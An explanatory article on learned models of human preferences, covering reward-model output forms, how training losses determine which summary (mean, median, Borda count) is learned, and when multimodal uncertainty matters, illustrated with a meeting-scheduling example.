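# Whether designers can choose the form of a learned model of human preferences

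## What a learned model of human preferences can return

A preference model is a function, learned from data about people, that predicts or scores what those people want. The input describes an option, such as a reply a chatbot might send, a path a robot might take or a time for a meeting. The output may be a number, a probability, a ranking or something else, and the type of output is the model's output form. Engineers call a preference model a reward model when they use it to train or steer an AI system. Much current research concerns reward models for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The score that a reward model gives an option stands in for the option's utility, a number for how good someone judges the option to be.

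### Training data and uses

Pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks one of two options, are the most common training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to neural networks that learn by trial and error. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and took three to five seconds on average to judge each pair. They could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they could not compare them, which excluded the pair from the data.

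Ratings score each option separately, though *IRPM* (2026) notes that they cost more to collect at scale than comparisons do. Rankings put several options in order. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) describes a scheme in which people rank K summaries from 1 to K, and tied summaries each get the average of the ranks they occupy. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) argues that less obvious signals also express a preference among options. Someone who demonstrates a task to a robot has chosen one path out of all those they could have shown. Someone who switches the robot off has preferred a halt to whatever it was about to do. Even a verbal instruction is a choice of one sentence over others, where each sentence picks out a set of acceptable paths. Text can also contribute through pretraining. One simple way to build a reward model,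 described in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is to start from a language model that has already learned to predict large amounts of ordinary writing.

A trained reward model is mostly used in one of two ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot stays the same but drafts N replies, and the system sends the one with the highest score. Recommender systems and automated judges that stand in for human experts use similar preference models. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a proposal to go further by learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour and having an AI system maximise it, so that the system could serve people's interests better than they do themselves.

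### From choices to scores

Most reward models connect scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the difference between two scores and passes it through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Suppose that reply A has a score of 2.0 and reply B a score of 0.9. The difference is 1.1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.75 that a rater picks A. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.9 would also give 0.75, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random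 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is clear. With that correction, the 0.75 falls to 0.725, and the prediction can't exceed 0.95 however large the difference is.

### The output forms

A preference model can return other things besides a score. The table lists the main forms of output, with invented values for the two replies.

| Output form | What comes out | Instance |
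|---|---|---|
| Score | One number per option | A: 2.0, B: 0.9 |
| Pairwise probability | The chance that someone prefers one option to another | 75% for A over B |
| Ordering | A ranking, perhaps with gaps | A above B |
| Distribution over scores | Probabilities for each possible score of an option | A: 30% one star, 10% three stars, 60% five stars |
| Posterior over utility functions | Probabilities for whole candidate functions, after seeing the data | 70% for a function with A at 2 and B at 0; 30% for one with A at 0 and B at 1 |
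| Sample | One draw from a distribution | "A is better" on this run, perhaps "B is better" on the next |

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, observes that most approaches rely on point estimates, which give a single score instead of a distribution. Single scores are convenient because reinforcement learning needs a number to maximize. A model that can only compare two replies is less convenient because, as *IRPM* notes, its verdicts must first be converted into calibrated scores.

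A model that returns scores also gives an ordering. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), the model takes in k replies and returns k scores, and training aims to make the resulting ranking match the human one. An ordering alone doesn't show how far apart the options are. It can also be incomplete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that a utility function can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences obey certain axioms, and that a single-number utility requires the person to be able to compare every pair of options. People sometimes can't do this when their values conflict. A partial order, or an interval of utilities instead of a single one, would allow for that. Christiano's contractors could report that they were unable to compare two clips, but the system discarded those answers,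 and the fitted model still compares the clips.

Distributions over scores can have different shapes. The model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian, a bell curve with one peak. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) returns a probability for each rating on a finite scale, so its distribution can peak at both ends of the scale and dip in between.

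A posterior over utility functions is the richest form in the table, and all the other forms can be calculated from it. Jeon and colleagues' rule for computing it is to multiply each candidate function's prior probability by the probability that a person with that function would have made the observed choice, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. The posterior is a joint distribution over the utilities of all options, so it records whether A is good in the same cases in which B is bad. Separate distributions for A and for B, known as marginals, lose that information. Computing the posterior is often intractable, and much of the work that Jeon and colleagues survey keeps only the single best-fitting function. An ensemble is a substitute that takes less computation. It consists of several models trained on resampled data, which are compared to see where they differ. Christiano and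 colleagues averaged the members of an ensemble to get a score and used the disagreement between them to pick which clips to show next. In some tasks, picking clips this way made the results worse.

Samples have become common because language models now do so much judging. *RightDiff* (2026) contrasts conventional reward models, which map a reply to a number, with newer ones that write a critique or rationale before giving a preference. This text can vary from run to run. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) says the standard remedy is to average repeated calls, but objects that averaging treats all the variation as noise when some of it may reflect real disagreement among the people the judge replaces.

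### What a distribution can be about

Lail's objection applies well beyond language models. The 75% for reply A could mean that the model has too little data about one particular user and assigns a 75% probability to her preferring A. More data about her would then move the figure towards 0 or 100. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, the kind that ensembles are meant to capture.

It could also mean that people differ, and that three in four prefer A. More data would not remove this spread, which need not follow a bell curve. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines two datasets with repeated human judgements and reports that disagreement is often clustered or polarised, rather than consisting of small fluctuations around a mean.

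A third possibility is that a single person is inconsistent and would pick A on three days out of four, which is easy to mistake for a difference in values. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent, particularly over pairs of similar texts. Agreement with the hired labellers was 38% on one task and 46% on another, where random guessing would give 25%. Agreement this low shows that the labels vary, but it isn't enough to establish that the labellers want different things.

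Finally, the 75% may describe what someone will say when asked rather than what they want. Lail distinguishes the score an annotator would settle on given unlimited care from the label the annotator actually gives. The two can differ because the annotator is rushed or answers strategically. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the trained model. Comparisons and ratings are all answers to questions, so a model that fits them perfectly is primarily a model of how people answer.

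For numerical ratings, Lail writes the variance of the next label as the sum of three terms: one annotator's noise, the spread between annotators, and the model's ignorance of the group's average. Suppose each annotator's ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the annotators form two equal camps whose averages differ by 0.6, and the model is unsure of the group's average by a standard deviation of 0.2. The terms are then 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.14. More labels can reduce only the last term, so the total can't fall below 0.10. Lail tested a version of this split on 500 three-sided dice of known bias, which a language model judged from written descriptions. As rolls were added, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of the dice's spread stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true 0.892. Dice are far simpler than people, and the test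 shows only that the separation is possible when the truth is known.

The form of the output alone does not show whether a distribution describes ignorance due to limited data or the effect of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is not part of the model's input. In *RewardUQ*, a score comes with a margin of uncertainty that reflects limited data. The models of Siththaranjan and colleagues return a similar-looking mean and variance, but the variance reflects hidden context and may remain however much data is collected.

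### Where the form sits

The word "form" is ambiguous as well, because a preference model has a form in three different places.

The first is the network's internal representation. The network converts a reply into a long list of numbers, and usually a single linear layer at the end turns that list into a score. The list may contain much that the score omits. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests the representations directly, with six tasks for different dimensions of preference, and finds that reward models often capture several of those dimensions poorly. In 2020, forum users disputed whether training for prediction alone would leave anything inside a network identifiable as a person's values.

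The trained output depends on the output head (the last part of the network) and the loss (the error formula that training minimizes). Designers can easily swap the head. For example, the scoring model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* begins as a copy of a language model, with the layer that produces words replaced by one that produces a number. Replacing the score with a distribution is not much harder. In the short talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) calls it "almost a drop in replacement" with some simple changes to the loss.

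The last factor is the query, which is what designers ask the model for after training. They can ask a model that holds a distribution for its mean, a low quantile (a value that the utility will probably exceed) or a sample. They can ask a language model to score replies one at a time or as a list. *RMGAP* (2026) tested both methods with two large language models. The best run used the list query and reached 69.77% accuracy on pairs, almost the same as the 69.97% of the best conventional reward model. However, it scored only 16.34% on a measure of ranking consistency, compared with 57.95% for the conventional model. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the query, but it does suggest that a language model that can return a ranking on request need not hold a stable one.

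### A meeting at 9:00 or 17:00

For example, suppose an assistant program has to schedule a meeting for 9:00 or 17:00 but has no information about whether the user is a morning type or an evening type.

| Type of user | Probability | Utility of 9:00 | Utility of 17:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Evening | 0.4 | −2 | 1 |

Here the probabilities represent uncertainty about one person, which a single honest answer from the user would remove. The same table can also describe a population in which 60% of people are morning types and 40% are evening types. Asking one of them then reveals that person's type but doesn't change the split. This second reading also assumes that utilities are comparable between people, so that an evening type's loss of 2 at 9:00 is larger than a morning type's gain of 1.

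A preference model for this user could return two scores, a ranking of the two times, a pair of distributions or the whole table. The designer may determine which of these it returns, through the loss and the output head. The data may determine it, if people's answers fit more than one version of the table equally well. Or training the network to predict well may favour some forms over others inside it, whatever the designer intended.

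## How the training loss decides which summary is learned

Training adjusts the network to make the average loss, a penalty for mismatches with the data, as low as possible. When people's answers vary for reasons that the model's input doesn't show, no single number fits them all. The number with the lowest average loss is a compromise, and which compromise it is depends on the loss used. Since designers choose the loss, they seem to choose the summary as well, whether that is the mean utility, the median or the whole distribution.

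### Losses and their summaries

Suppose that many users honestly rate a 9:00 meeting on a common scale. As in the earlier example, 60% are morning types, who give it 1, and 40% are evening types, who give it −2. The model has no information about who is rating and must output one number x. Write Y for the rating of a random user and E for the average over users. Under squared error, the average penalty is

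E[(x − Y)²] = x² − 2x·E[Y] + E[Y²]

The slope of this curve is 2x − 2E[Y], so its lowest point is at the mean, x = E[Y]. For the 9:00 meeting, the mean is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, a rating no user gave.

Minimizing absolute error, |x − Y|, gives the median. If x moves up by a small step, the penalty falls by that step for every rating above x and grows by the same step for every rating below it. Moving up therefore lowers the average penalty as long as more than half of the ratings lie above x. With 60% of the ratings at 1, the best output is 1, where the average penalty is 1.2. At the mean of −0.2, it would be 1.44.

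The pinball loss adds 1 − α for each unit by which x is too high and α for each unit by which x is too low, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. The average loss is lowest when a share α of the ratings lies below x, which makes x the α-quantile. With α = 0.1, guessing too high adds nine times as much loss per unit as guessing too low, and the best output for 9:00 drops to −2.

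To learn a whole distribution, the model has to output probabilities. The logarithmic score penalises it by −log of the probability it gave to the rating that occurred. Suppose the true ratings are 1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and the model gives them probabilities q and 1 − q. The average penalty is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. The penalty is 0.673 there, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true distribution scores better on average than reporting any other, and *The query complexity of scoring rules* (2014) lists the logarithmic rule as a popular example. A model trained this way on one option at a time still learns only each option's marginal distribution.

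Different losses can lead to the same summary. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) describes Savage's classical result that, under mild conditions, the losses that lead to the mean are exactly the Bregman functions, a large family that includes squared error. In comparison data, every label is a yes or a no. When such labels are coded as 1 or 0, the mean is the probability of a yes, and the proper scores for that probability, including the logarithmic score, also belong to this family.

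### Summaries that no loss rewards

A summary of a distribution is elicitable if there is a loss function that only that summary minimizes on average. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but the variance is not. Gneiting credits the term to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008) and the idea to earlier work by Osband.

Osband's test shows why the variance is not elicitable. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of them must also have that value. This is because the average penalty under a mixture is a weighted average of the penalties under its parts, so an output that is best for both parts is also best for the mixture. The variance fails this test. If everyone rates one reply 0 and everyone rates another 1, the ratings of each have a variance of 0, but an equal mixture of the two, with half the ratings at 0 and half at 1, has a variance of 0.25.

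Designers can get around this with a second output. One output learns the mean of Y and the other learns the mean of Y², both through squared error. The variance is the second minus the square of the first, which gives 2.2 − 0.04 = 2.16 for 9:00 and 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24 for 17:00. The thesis *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that expected shortfall, the average over the worst outcomes, is also elicitable only in combination with another quantity. So a designer can't directly train a single output to give a cautious score such as the average utility among the unhappiest 10% of users.

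The mode, or most likely value, is elicitable on a scale with a finite number of ratings, because a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit leads to the most common rating. On a continuous scale, an exact hit has probability zero, so the loss has to count any output within some tolerance c as a hit. The best output is then the midpoint of the interval of width 2c that contains the most probability, as Gneiting explains. This midpoint approaches the mode as c shrinks, at least for continuous densities, but Gneiting did not know whether any loss would give the mode exactly. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, showed that none does.

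Heinrich's proof relied on distributions with a tall spike that contains so little probability that a sample could easily miss it. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, doubted that such cases matter much in practice and extended the result to smooth distributions with a single peak. If a distribution is flat between 0 and 1 except for a very slight bump at 0.2, an output of 0.2 must have a lower average penalty than an output of 0.8. If the bump is at 0.8 instead, 0.8 must have the lower average penalty. As the bump shrinks, both distributions approach the same flat one, so in the limit the two outputs must have equal average penalties. Repeating the argument for intervals of every size and position shows that the penalty can't depend on the output.

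The indirect route that works for the variance doesn't work for the mode either. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that one can't calculate the mode from a small set of summaries of the usual well-behaved kind. A designer who wants the most common utility has to accept a tolerance, divide the scale into bins, or fit a whole distribution and find its peak.

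### Comparison data and hidden context

Comparisons, unlike ratings, contain no utilities. If a model could output a separate probability for every pair of options, it would learn from the logarithmic scoring rule the share of people who prefer one option to the other. A Bradley–Terry model has only one score per option, so it must predict every share from the difference between two scores. When people disagree, there may be no set of scores that reproduces all the shares.

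Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which compromise training produces. They write utility as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context, which the model doesn't receive. This context may be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions given to a particular group of annotators. Comparisons can show only p(a, b), the probability that a random judgement favours a over b as z varies across judgements.

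In voting theory, the Borda count of an option a is the average of p(a, b) over all options b, with a's comparison to itself counted as one half. Bradley–Terry training provably ranks options by their Borda counts if every pair is equally likely to appear in the data, the data is unlimited, and the model can give each option any score.

The proof looks at the minimum of the loss, where the slope with respect to each score s(a) is zero. Leaving out any penalty on large scores, this condition works out as

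Σ_b σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

where σ is the logistic function and the sums run over all options b. The right-hand side counts the wins that option a actually gets, and is its Borda count times the number of options. The left-hand side counts the wins that the scores predict for it. Now replace s(a) on the left with a variable t. The result, f(t) = Σ_b σ(t − s(b)), is the same function for every option, and it rises with t. An option with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score, and one with fewer wins a lower score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a proof along these lines and trace the equation back through Bradley and Terry to Zermelo.

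Least-squares regression on ratings instead gives each option its expected utility, the mean of u(a, z) over the hidden context z, as derived above. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is also a mean, but of percentiles. It replaces each person's utility for an option with its percentile among all that person's utilities, then averages the percentiles. How strongly someone feels about an option matters only if it changes the option's place in their own ranking.

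Their example is a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. But low-income students may need this information to be able to afford college. Regression on utilities would favour including it, whereas comparisons show only that most users prefer other content.

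The difference goes beyond siding with the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options, which could be replies in different tones.

| Reply | Utilities | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Plain | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Curt | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Everyone who gives the plain reply only 1 gives the sarcastic reply 0. A 60% majority prefers the sarcastic reply to the plain one, and the sarcastic reply also has the highest expected utility. Bradley–Terry training still ranks the plain reply first, because the plain reply beats the curt reply 90% of the time, while the sarcastic reply beats it only 60% of the time.

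The ranking also depends on which replies are in the pool. Removing the curt reply would put the sarcastic one first. So would keeping the curt reply and adding two near-copies of the sarcastic one, which would then have a Borda count of 0.54 against 0.52. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of one answer. They describe a version of the loss, from Procaccia and colleagues, that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others. It solves the problem only relative to a chosen measure of how similar two replies are.

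Preference learning and regression agree on the ranking in some conditions, such as when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, except for some unusual noise distributions. Ordinary lapses of attention might come close to this. Differences between morning and evening types do not, because the two types' utilities differ by 3 for 9:00 and by 1 in the opposite direction for 17:00.

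Bradley–Terry scores do measure strength of preference when all the comparisons come from one person whose choices vary randomly in exactly the way the formula describes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that enough of these comparisons recover the person's utilities up to a constant. But comparisons pooled from different users, without labels showing who made each one, don't in general determine expected utility, whatever loss is used.

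Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equaled its number. From 0.8 up, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Expected utility rises steadily across the whole range, but the Borda count falls from about 0.9 for options just below 0.8 to about 0.45 for those just above it. The scores from standard preference learning closely followed the Borda count.

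They also trained reward models on real chatbot conversations, with labels for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for a mixture of the two. A language model relabelled half of the data so that the criterion could not be inferred from the prompt. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the mixed model in 25.1%. The mixed model's result fits the theory but is weaker evidence for it than the artificial data, because almost any way of averaging the two criteria would produce a rate between the other two.

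### The meeting under each loss

Suppose the assistant's designers collect data from many users about both meeting times, again with 60% morning types and no record of anyone's type. When asked to choose between them, 60% of users pick 9:00. The Bradley–Terry scores fit this exactly when σ(gap) = 0.6, which gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 in favour of 9:00. In the table, 17:00 has a Bradley–Terry score of 0 as the reference point.

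| Training | 9:00 | 17:00 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on ratings (mean) | −0.2 | 0.4 | 17:00 |
| Absolute error on ratings (median) | 1 | 0 | 9:00 |
| Pinball loss on ratings, α = 0.1 | −2 | 0 | 17:00 |
| Bradley–Terry on comparisons | 0.405 | 0 | 9:00 |

Every row describes the same people. If evening types hated 9:00 a hundred times as much, at −200 instead of −2, the mean for 9:00 would fall to −79.4, but the median and the Bradley–Terry score would not change. With the pinball loss, which meeting scores higher also depends on α. The 17:00 meeting scores higher when α is below 0.4, the 9:00 meeting scores higher between 0.4 and 0.6, and both score 1 above 0.6.

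An assistant meant to maximise expected utility needs the means and should choose 17:00. But the means, unlike comparisons, depend on a common scale for different people's utilities, so Bradley–Terry training doesn't necessarily get the meeting wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as a rule that favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

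### Premises of the argument

These results all assume that the model reaches the minimum of its loss, has unlimited data and can give each option any score. With limited data, the model learns the summary of the sample. If only 11 users rate the meetings, there is about a 25% chance that most of them are evening types. The median for 9:00 is then −2 instead of 1, and the choice changes to 17:00. With 101 users, the chance is about 2%. Real datasets rarely contain even 11 judgements of the same reply, so a reward model has to pool judgements of different replies that it represents as similar, and the loss doesn't determine which replies those are.

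The premise about capacity matters more, because a model that can't fit the right summary may break basic requirements. For example, a reward model might score replies by length alone, multiplying the number of sentences by a learned weight. If every rater prefers a two-sentence reply to a one-sentence reply, and either of these to a ten-sentence reply, and all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weight is about −0.39 per sentence. The model therefore ranks the one-sentence reply above the two-sentence reply, contrary to every rater's preference, because the comparisons with the ten-sentence reply dominate the fit.

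No weight on length could have ranked all three replies correctly. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found failures even when a suitable reward was available. In their setting, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes it, each annotator's preferences follow a linear score over the same features that the reward model uses. Any single annotator's score would respect a unanimous preference, but the reward that minimises the loss can violate it. The result covers a broad class of convex losses, so switching between them doesn't reliably prevent the problem. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different learning algorithm and reports fewer violations than linear Bradley–Terry, but still some. The proofs show that failures exist, mostly for linear scores on fixed features,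 but not how often a large network, which also learns its features, ranks replies against a unanimous preference.

The loss sometimes has no minimum, so what counts as successful optimisation is partly a matter of definition. If every user picked 9:00, a larger score gap would always fit a little better, and the final gap would depend on when training stopped. Designers can prevent this by penalising large scores. In the meeting example, a penalty with a weight of 0.1 on the scale that Siththaranjan and colleagues use would shrink the gap from 0.405 to about 0.34. Their theorem covers such penalties, so the ranking stays the same, but the score gap no longer matches the 60% of users who chose 9:00.

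The designer has to know which summary the loss rewards. Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process always forecast the true mean, an optimist always forecast 5 and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, with 0.96 against 0.97. When the error was divided by the forecast, the optimist did best. If the statistician had known that the forecasts would be judged on absolute error, she could have forecast the median and scored 0.86.

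Designers of reward models can make the same mistake by treating Bradley–Terry scores as expected utilities. They can also change which summary is learned without changing the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce several annotators' judgements of a pair to a single majority label before training. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each option wins. In the three-tone example, the sarcastic reply wins both of its contests, so training on majority labels ranks it first, whereas training on the individual judgements with the same loss ranks the plain reply first.

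## When uncertainty has several peaks, and when a single estimate misleads

A distribution is multimodal when it has several peaks, with less probable values between them. The term describes the distribution's shape rather than its width, so a broad bell curve can have a larger variance than two sharp peaks close together. Reducing a multimodal distribution to a point estimate can do harm, depending on which quantity the estimate summarises.

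In the meeting example, the assistant could predict the user's preferred time instead of her utilities. That time is 9:00 with probability 0.6 and 17:00 with probability 0.4, so its mean is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 17 = 12.2 hours, or 12:12, which suits neither type. Adding a margin of error doesn't help much. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation (about 3.9 hours) is highest at 12:12, where the true probability is zero, and places about 55% of its probability between 10:00 and 16:00, although neither type prefers any time in that range.

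Averaging the utilities of each option avoids this error. The means are still −0.2 for 9:00 and 0.4 for 17:00, so the assistant picks 17:00, which one of the two types wants. Suppose a midday meeting is also possible. The assistant rejects it if both types give it a utility of −1, but picks it if both give it 0.5. Averaging utilities therefore leads to a compromise only when people value it enough, whereas averaging times leads to one regardless.

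### Averages of correct answers

Bishop (1994) gives the classic statement of the problem in *Mixture Density Networks*. Bishop studied inverse problems, where one works back from an effect to its cause. Several causes can have the same effect, and the average of several solutions may not be a solution.

His first example generates x from t by the formula

x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt) + noise

where t runs from 0 to 1 and the noise is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. Apart from the noise, each t gives one x. Bishop trained a small network on 1,000 such points to predict x from t by squared error, and it fitted them very well. He then swapped the roles of the two variables and trained a network to predict t from the same values of x. The fit was poor even with 20 hidden units instead of 5 and some careful tuning.

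For example, the formula shows that x = 0.65 could have come from values of t between 0.25 and 0.44 or between 0.82 and 0.91. Minimizing squared error makes the network predict the mean, which is about 0.51. But t = 0.51 gives an x of about 0.49, and the noise can't raise that above 0.59, so the network's best prediction under its loss is a value of t that could not have produced x = 0.65.

Bishop's second example is a robot arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. The network receives a target position for the hand and must return the two joint angles. The arm can reach many positions with the elbow either up or down. Averaging the two pairs of angles always gives a straight arm, which puts the hand at the outer edge of its reach instead of on the target. The best network trained by squared error had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.0578, almost 6% of the arm's full length. A mixture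 density network, which outputs the weights, centres and widths of several bell curves, reduced the error to 0.0053.

Bishop suggests getting a single answer from such a distribution by taking the centre of the most probable branch. This works for the arm because both postures reach the target. It works less well for the meeting, where only one of the two times is right for the user and one mistake is worse than the other. Acting on the most probable type means choosing 9:00, with a mean utility of −0.2. As with the median, the choice doesn't depend on how much evening types dislike 9:00. The same failure can occur with one peak, because the mode of a lopsided distribution also leaves out a long tail of bad outcomes.

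The most probable answer also has more than one definition. Suppose morning types prefer times around 9:00 with a standard deviation of one hour, while evening types prefer times around 17:00 with a standard deviation of half an hour. The morning peak still contains 60% of the probability, but the evening peak is a third taller because it is narrower. Bishop distinguishes the highest peak from the branch with the most probability, and notes that the second is less sensitive to peaks that sparse data makes artificially narrow.

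### Why the mean utility can be enough

A defender of single scores could accept all of this and reply that an agent can make decisions without knowing about the peaks. An agent that maximises expected utility, has fixed beliefs and can't learn more before acting needs only the mean utility of each option.

The proof takes one line. Suppose that option d leads to outcome s with probability P(s | d), and that the agent gives probability pᵢ to the candidate utility function uᵢ. The expected utility of d is

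Σᵢ pᵢ Σₛ P(s | d) uᵢ(s) = Σₛ P(s | d) [Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(s)]

The order of the sums makes no difference, and the bracket on the right is the mean utility of outcome s. Any two posteriors with the same means therefore lead to the same choice, however many peaks they have. The assistant should treat a user who is 60% likely to be a morning type as it would treat a user whose utilities are known to be −0.2 for 9:00 and 0.4 for 17:00. The choice is no worse for the fact that no such user exists in the example. The joint distribution is also unnecessary, because each mean depends only on the marginal distribution for its own outcome.

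*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) already described this result as well known when applying it to decisions about prenatal tests. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) used it for software that makes choices for a user, and specified that the result gives the value of a state of belief when the system must decide immediately.

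In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved a version of this result for reward functions and whole sequences of actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, from an expert's behaviour. Often several functions fit the behaviour. In one of their examples, the expert keeps returning to a state that leads back to itself or to two other states, and a high reward in any one of the three would explain this. Ramachandran and Amir consider posteriors with several peaks typical and argue that the mean represents them better than the most probable function.

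Their proof starts from a policy π, a rule that says which action to take in each state. If later rewards count for less by a constant factor per step, the value of following π from state s is

V(s, R) = w(s, π) · R

where R lists the reward of every state and w(s, π) lists how often the policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The visits don't depend on R, so the average value over the posterior is w(s, π) · E[R]. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward function therefore has the highest average value from every starting state.

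Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem more broadly than this argument supports. They measure the shortfall from the best possible value at each starting state, combine the shortfalls with a p-norm, and claim the result for every p. The linearity argument works for p = 1, where the shortfalls are added. With p = 2, the combined loss also depends on whether shortfalls at different starting states occur under the same reward function or different ones, and the mean reward doesn't contain that information.

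Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a counterexample to argue for choosing the most probable reward function rather than the posterior mean. Five states form a chain, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other always leads to the left end. The expert always takes the first action, which is optimal. Choi and Kim computed a posterior for the two end rewards from this behaviour. Under the best policy for the posterior mean, an agent that reaches the left end stays there, while the best policy for the most probable reward function matches the expert's.

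The theorem concerns average value over the posterior, not agreement with the expert, so this doesn't refute it. The posterior allowed for mistakes by the expert, so it gave some probability to reward functions under which the expert was acting badly. Choi and Kim show that the functions that make a given policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. An average of functions that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them, so if the posterior had excluded all other functions, the expert's policy would have been optimal for its mean.

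Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on simulated grids, using a prior that matched how they had generated the rewards. They measured how much value the learned policy lost compared with the expert's. The most probable function did better in all four settings where both results were available, losing 0.16 to 0.77, compared with 0.50 to 2.21 for the mean. But if the beliefs are accurate and the mean is computed exactly, no policy can lose less on average than the one based on the mean. The gap must therefore come from errors in the assumed model of the expert, from the random sampling used to estimate the mean, or from chance, since each figure averages only ten sets of training data. An approximate mean can still produce a worse policy than the most probable function, which is easier to compute.

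### What the result depends on

The proof requires the agent to care only about the average. A risk-averse planner, or an assistant that could ask the user before deciding, needs more than the average.

Averaging also requires a common scale, because it adds utilities from different candidate functions, and one person's choices don't provide such a scale. Dividing all of an evening type's utilities by ten would leave every choice she makes unchanged, including choices between gambles. But the means would become 0.52 for 9:00 and 0.04 for 17:00, and the assistant would switch to 9:00. Boutilier (2003) warns that decisions based on averages over utility functions are sensitive to how each function is represented. His 2002 paper scales every function so that the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If the two meeting times were the only outcomes, this would give means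 of 0.6 for 9:00 and 0.4 for 17:00, which is the same as a majority vote. In a footnote, he suggests that readers worried about this could treat utility as expected monetary value. The assistant could use the amount each type would pay to move the meeting, although the same amount of money matters more to some people than to others.

The outcome probabilities must also be the same for every candidate utility function. Suppose that evening types sleep through half of their 9:00 meetings, that morning types never do, and that everyone gives a missed meeting a utility of −4. The expected utility of scheduling 9:00 is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−4)) = −0.6. An assistant that separately averaged attendance (80%) and the utility of attending (−0.2) would get 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−4) = −0.96. To avoid this error, the assistant can calculate the expected utility for each type and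 then average the results.

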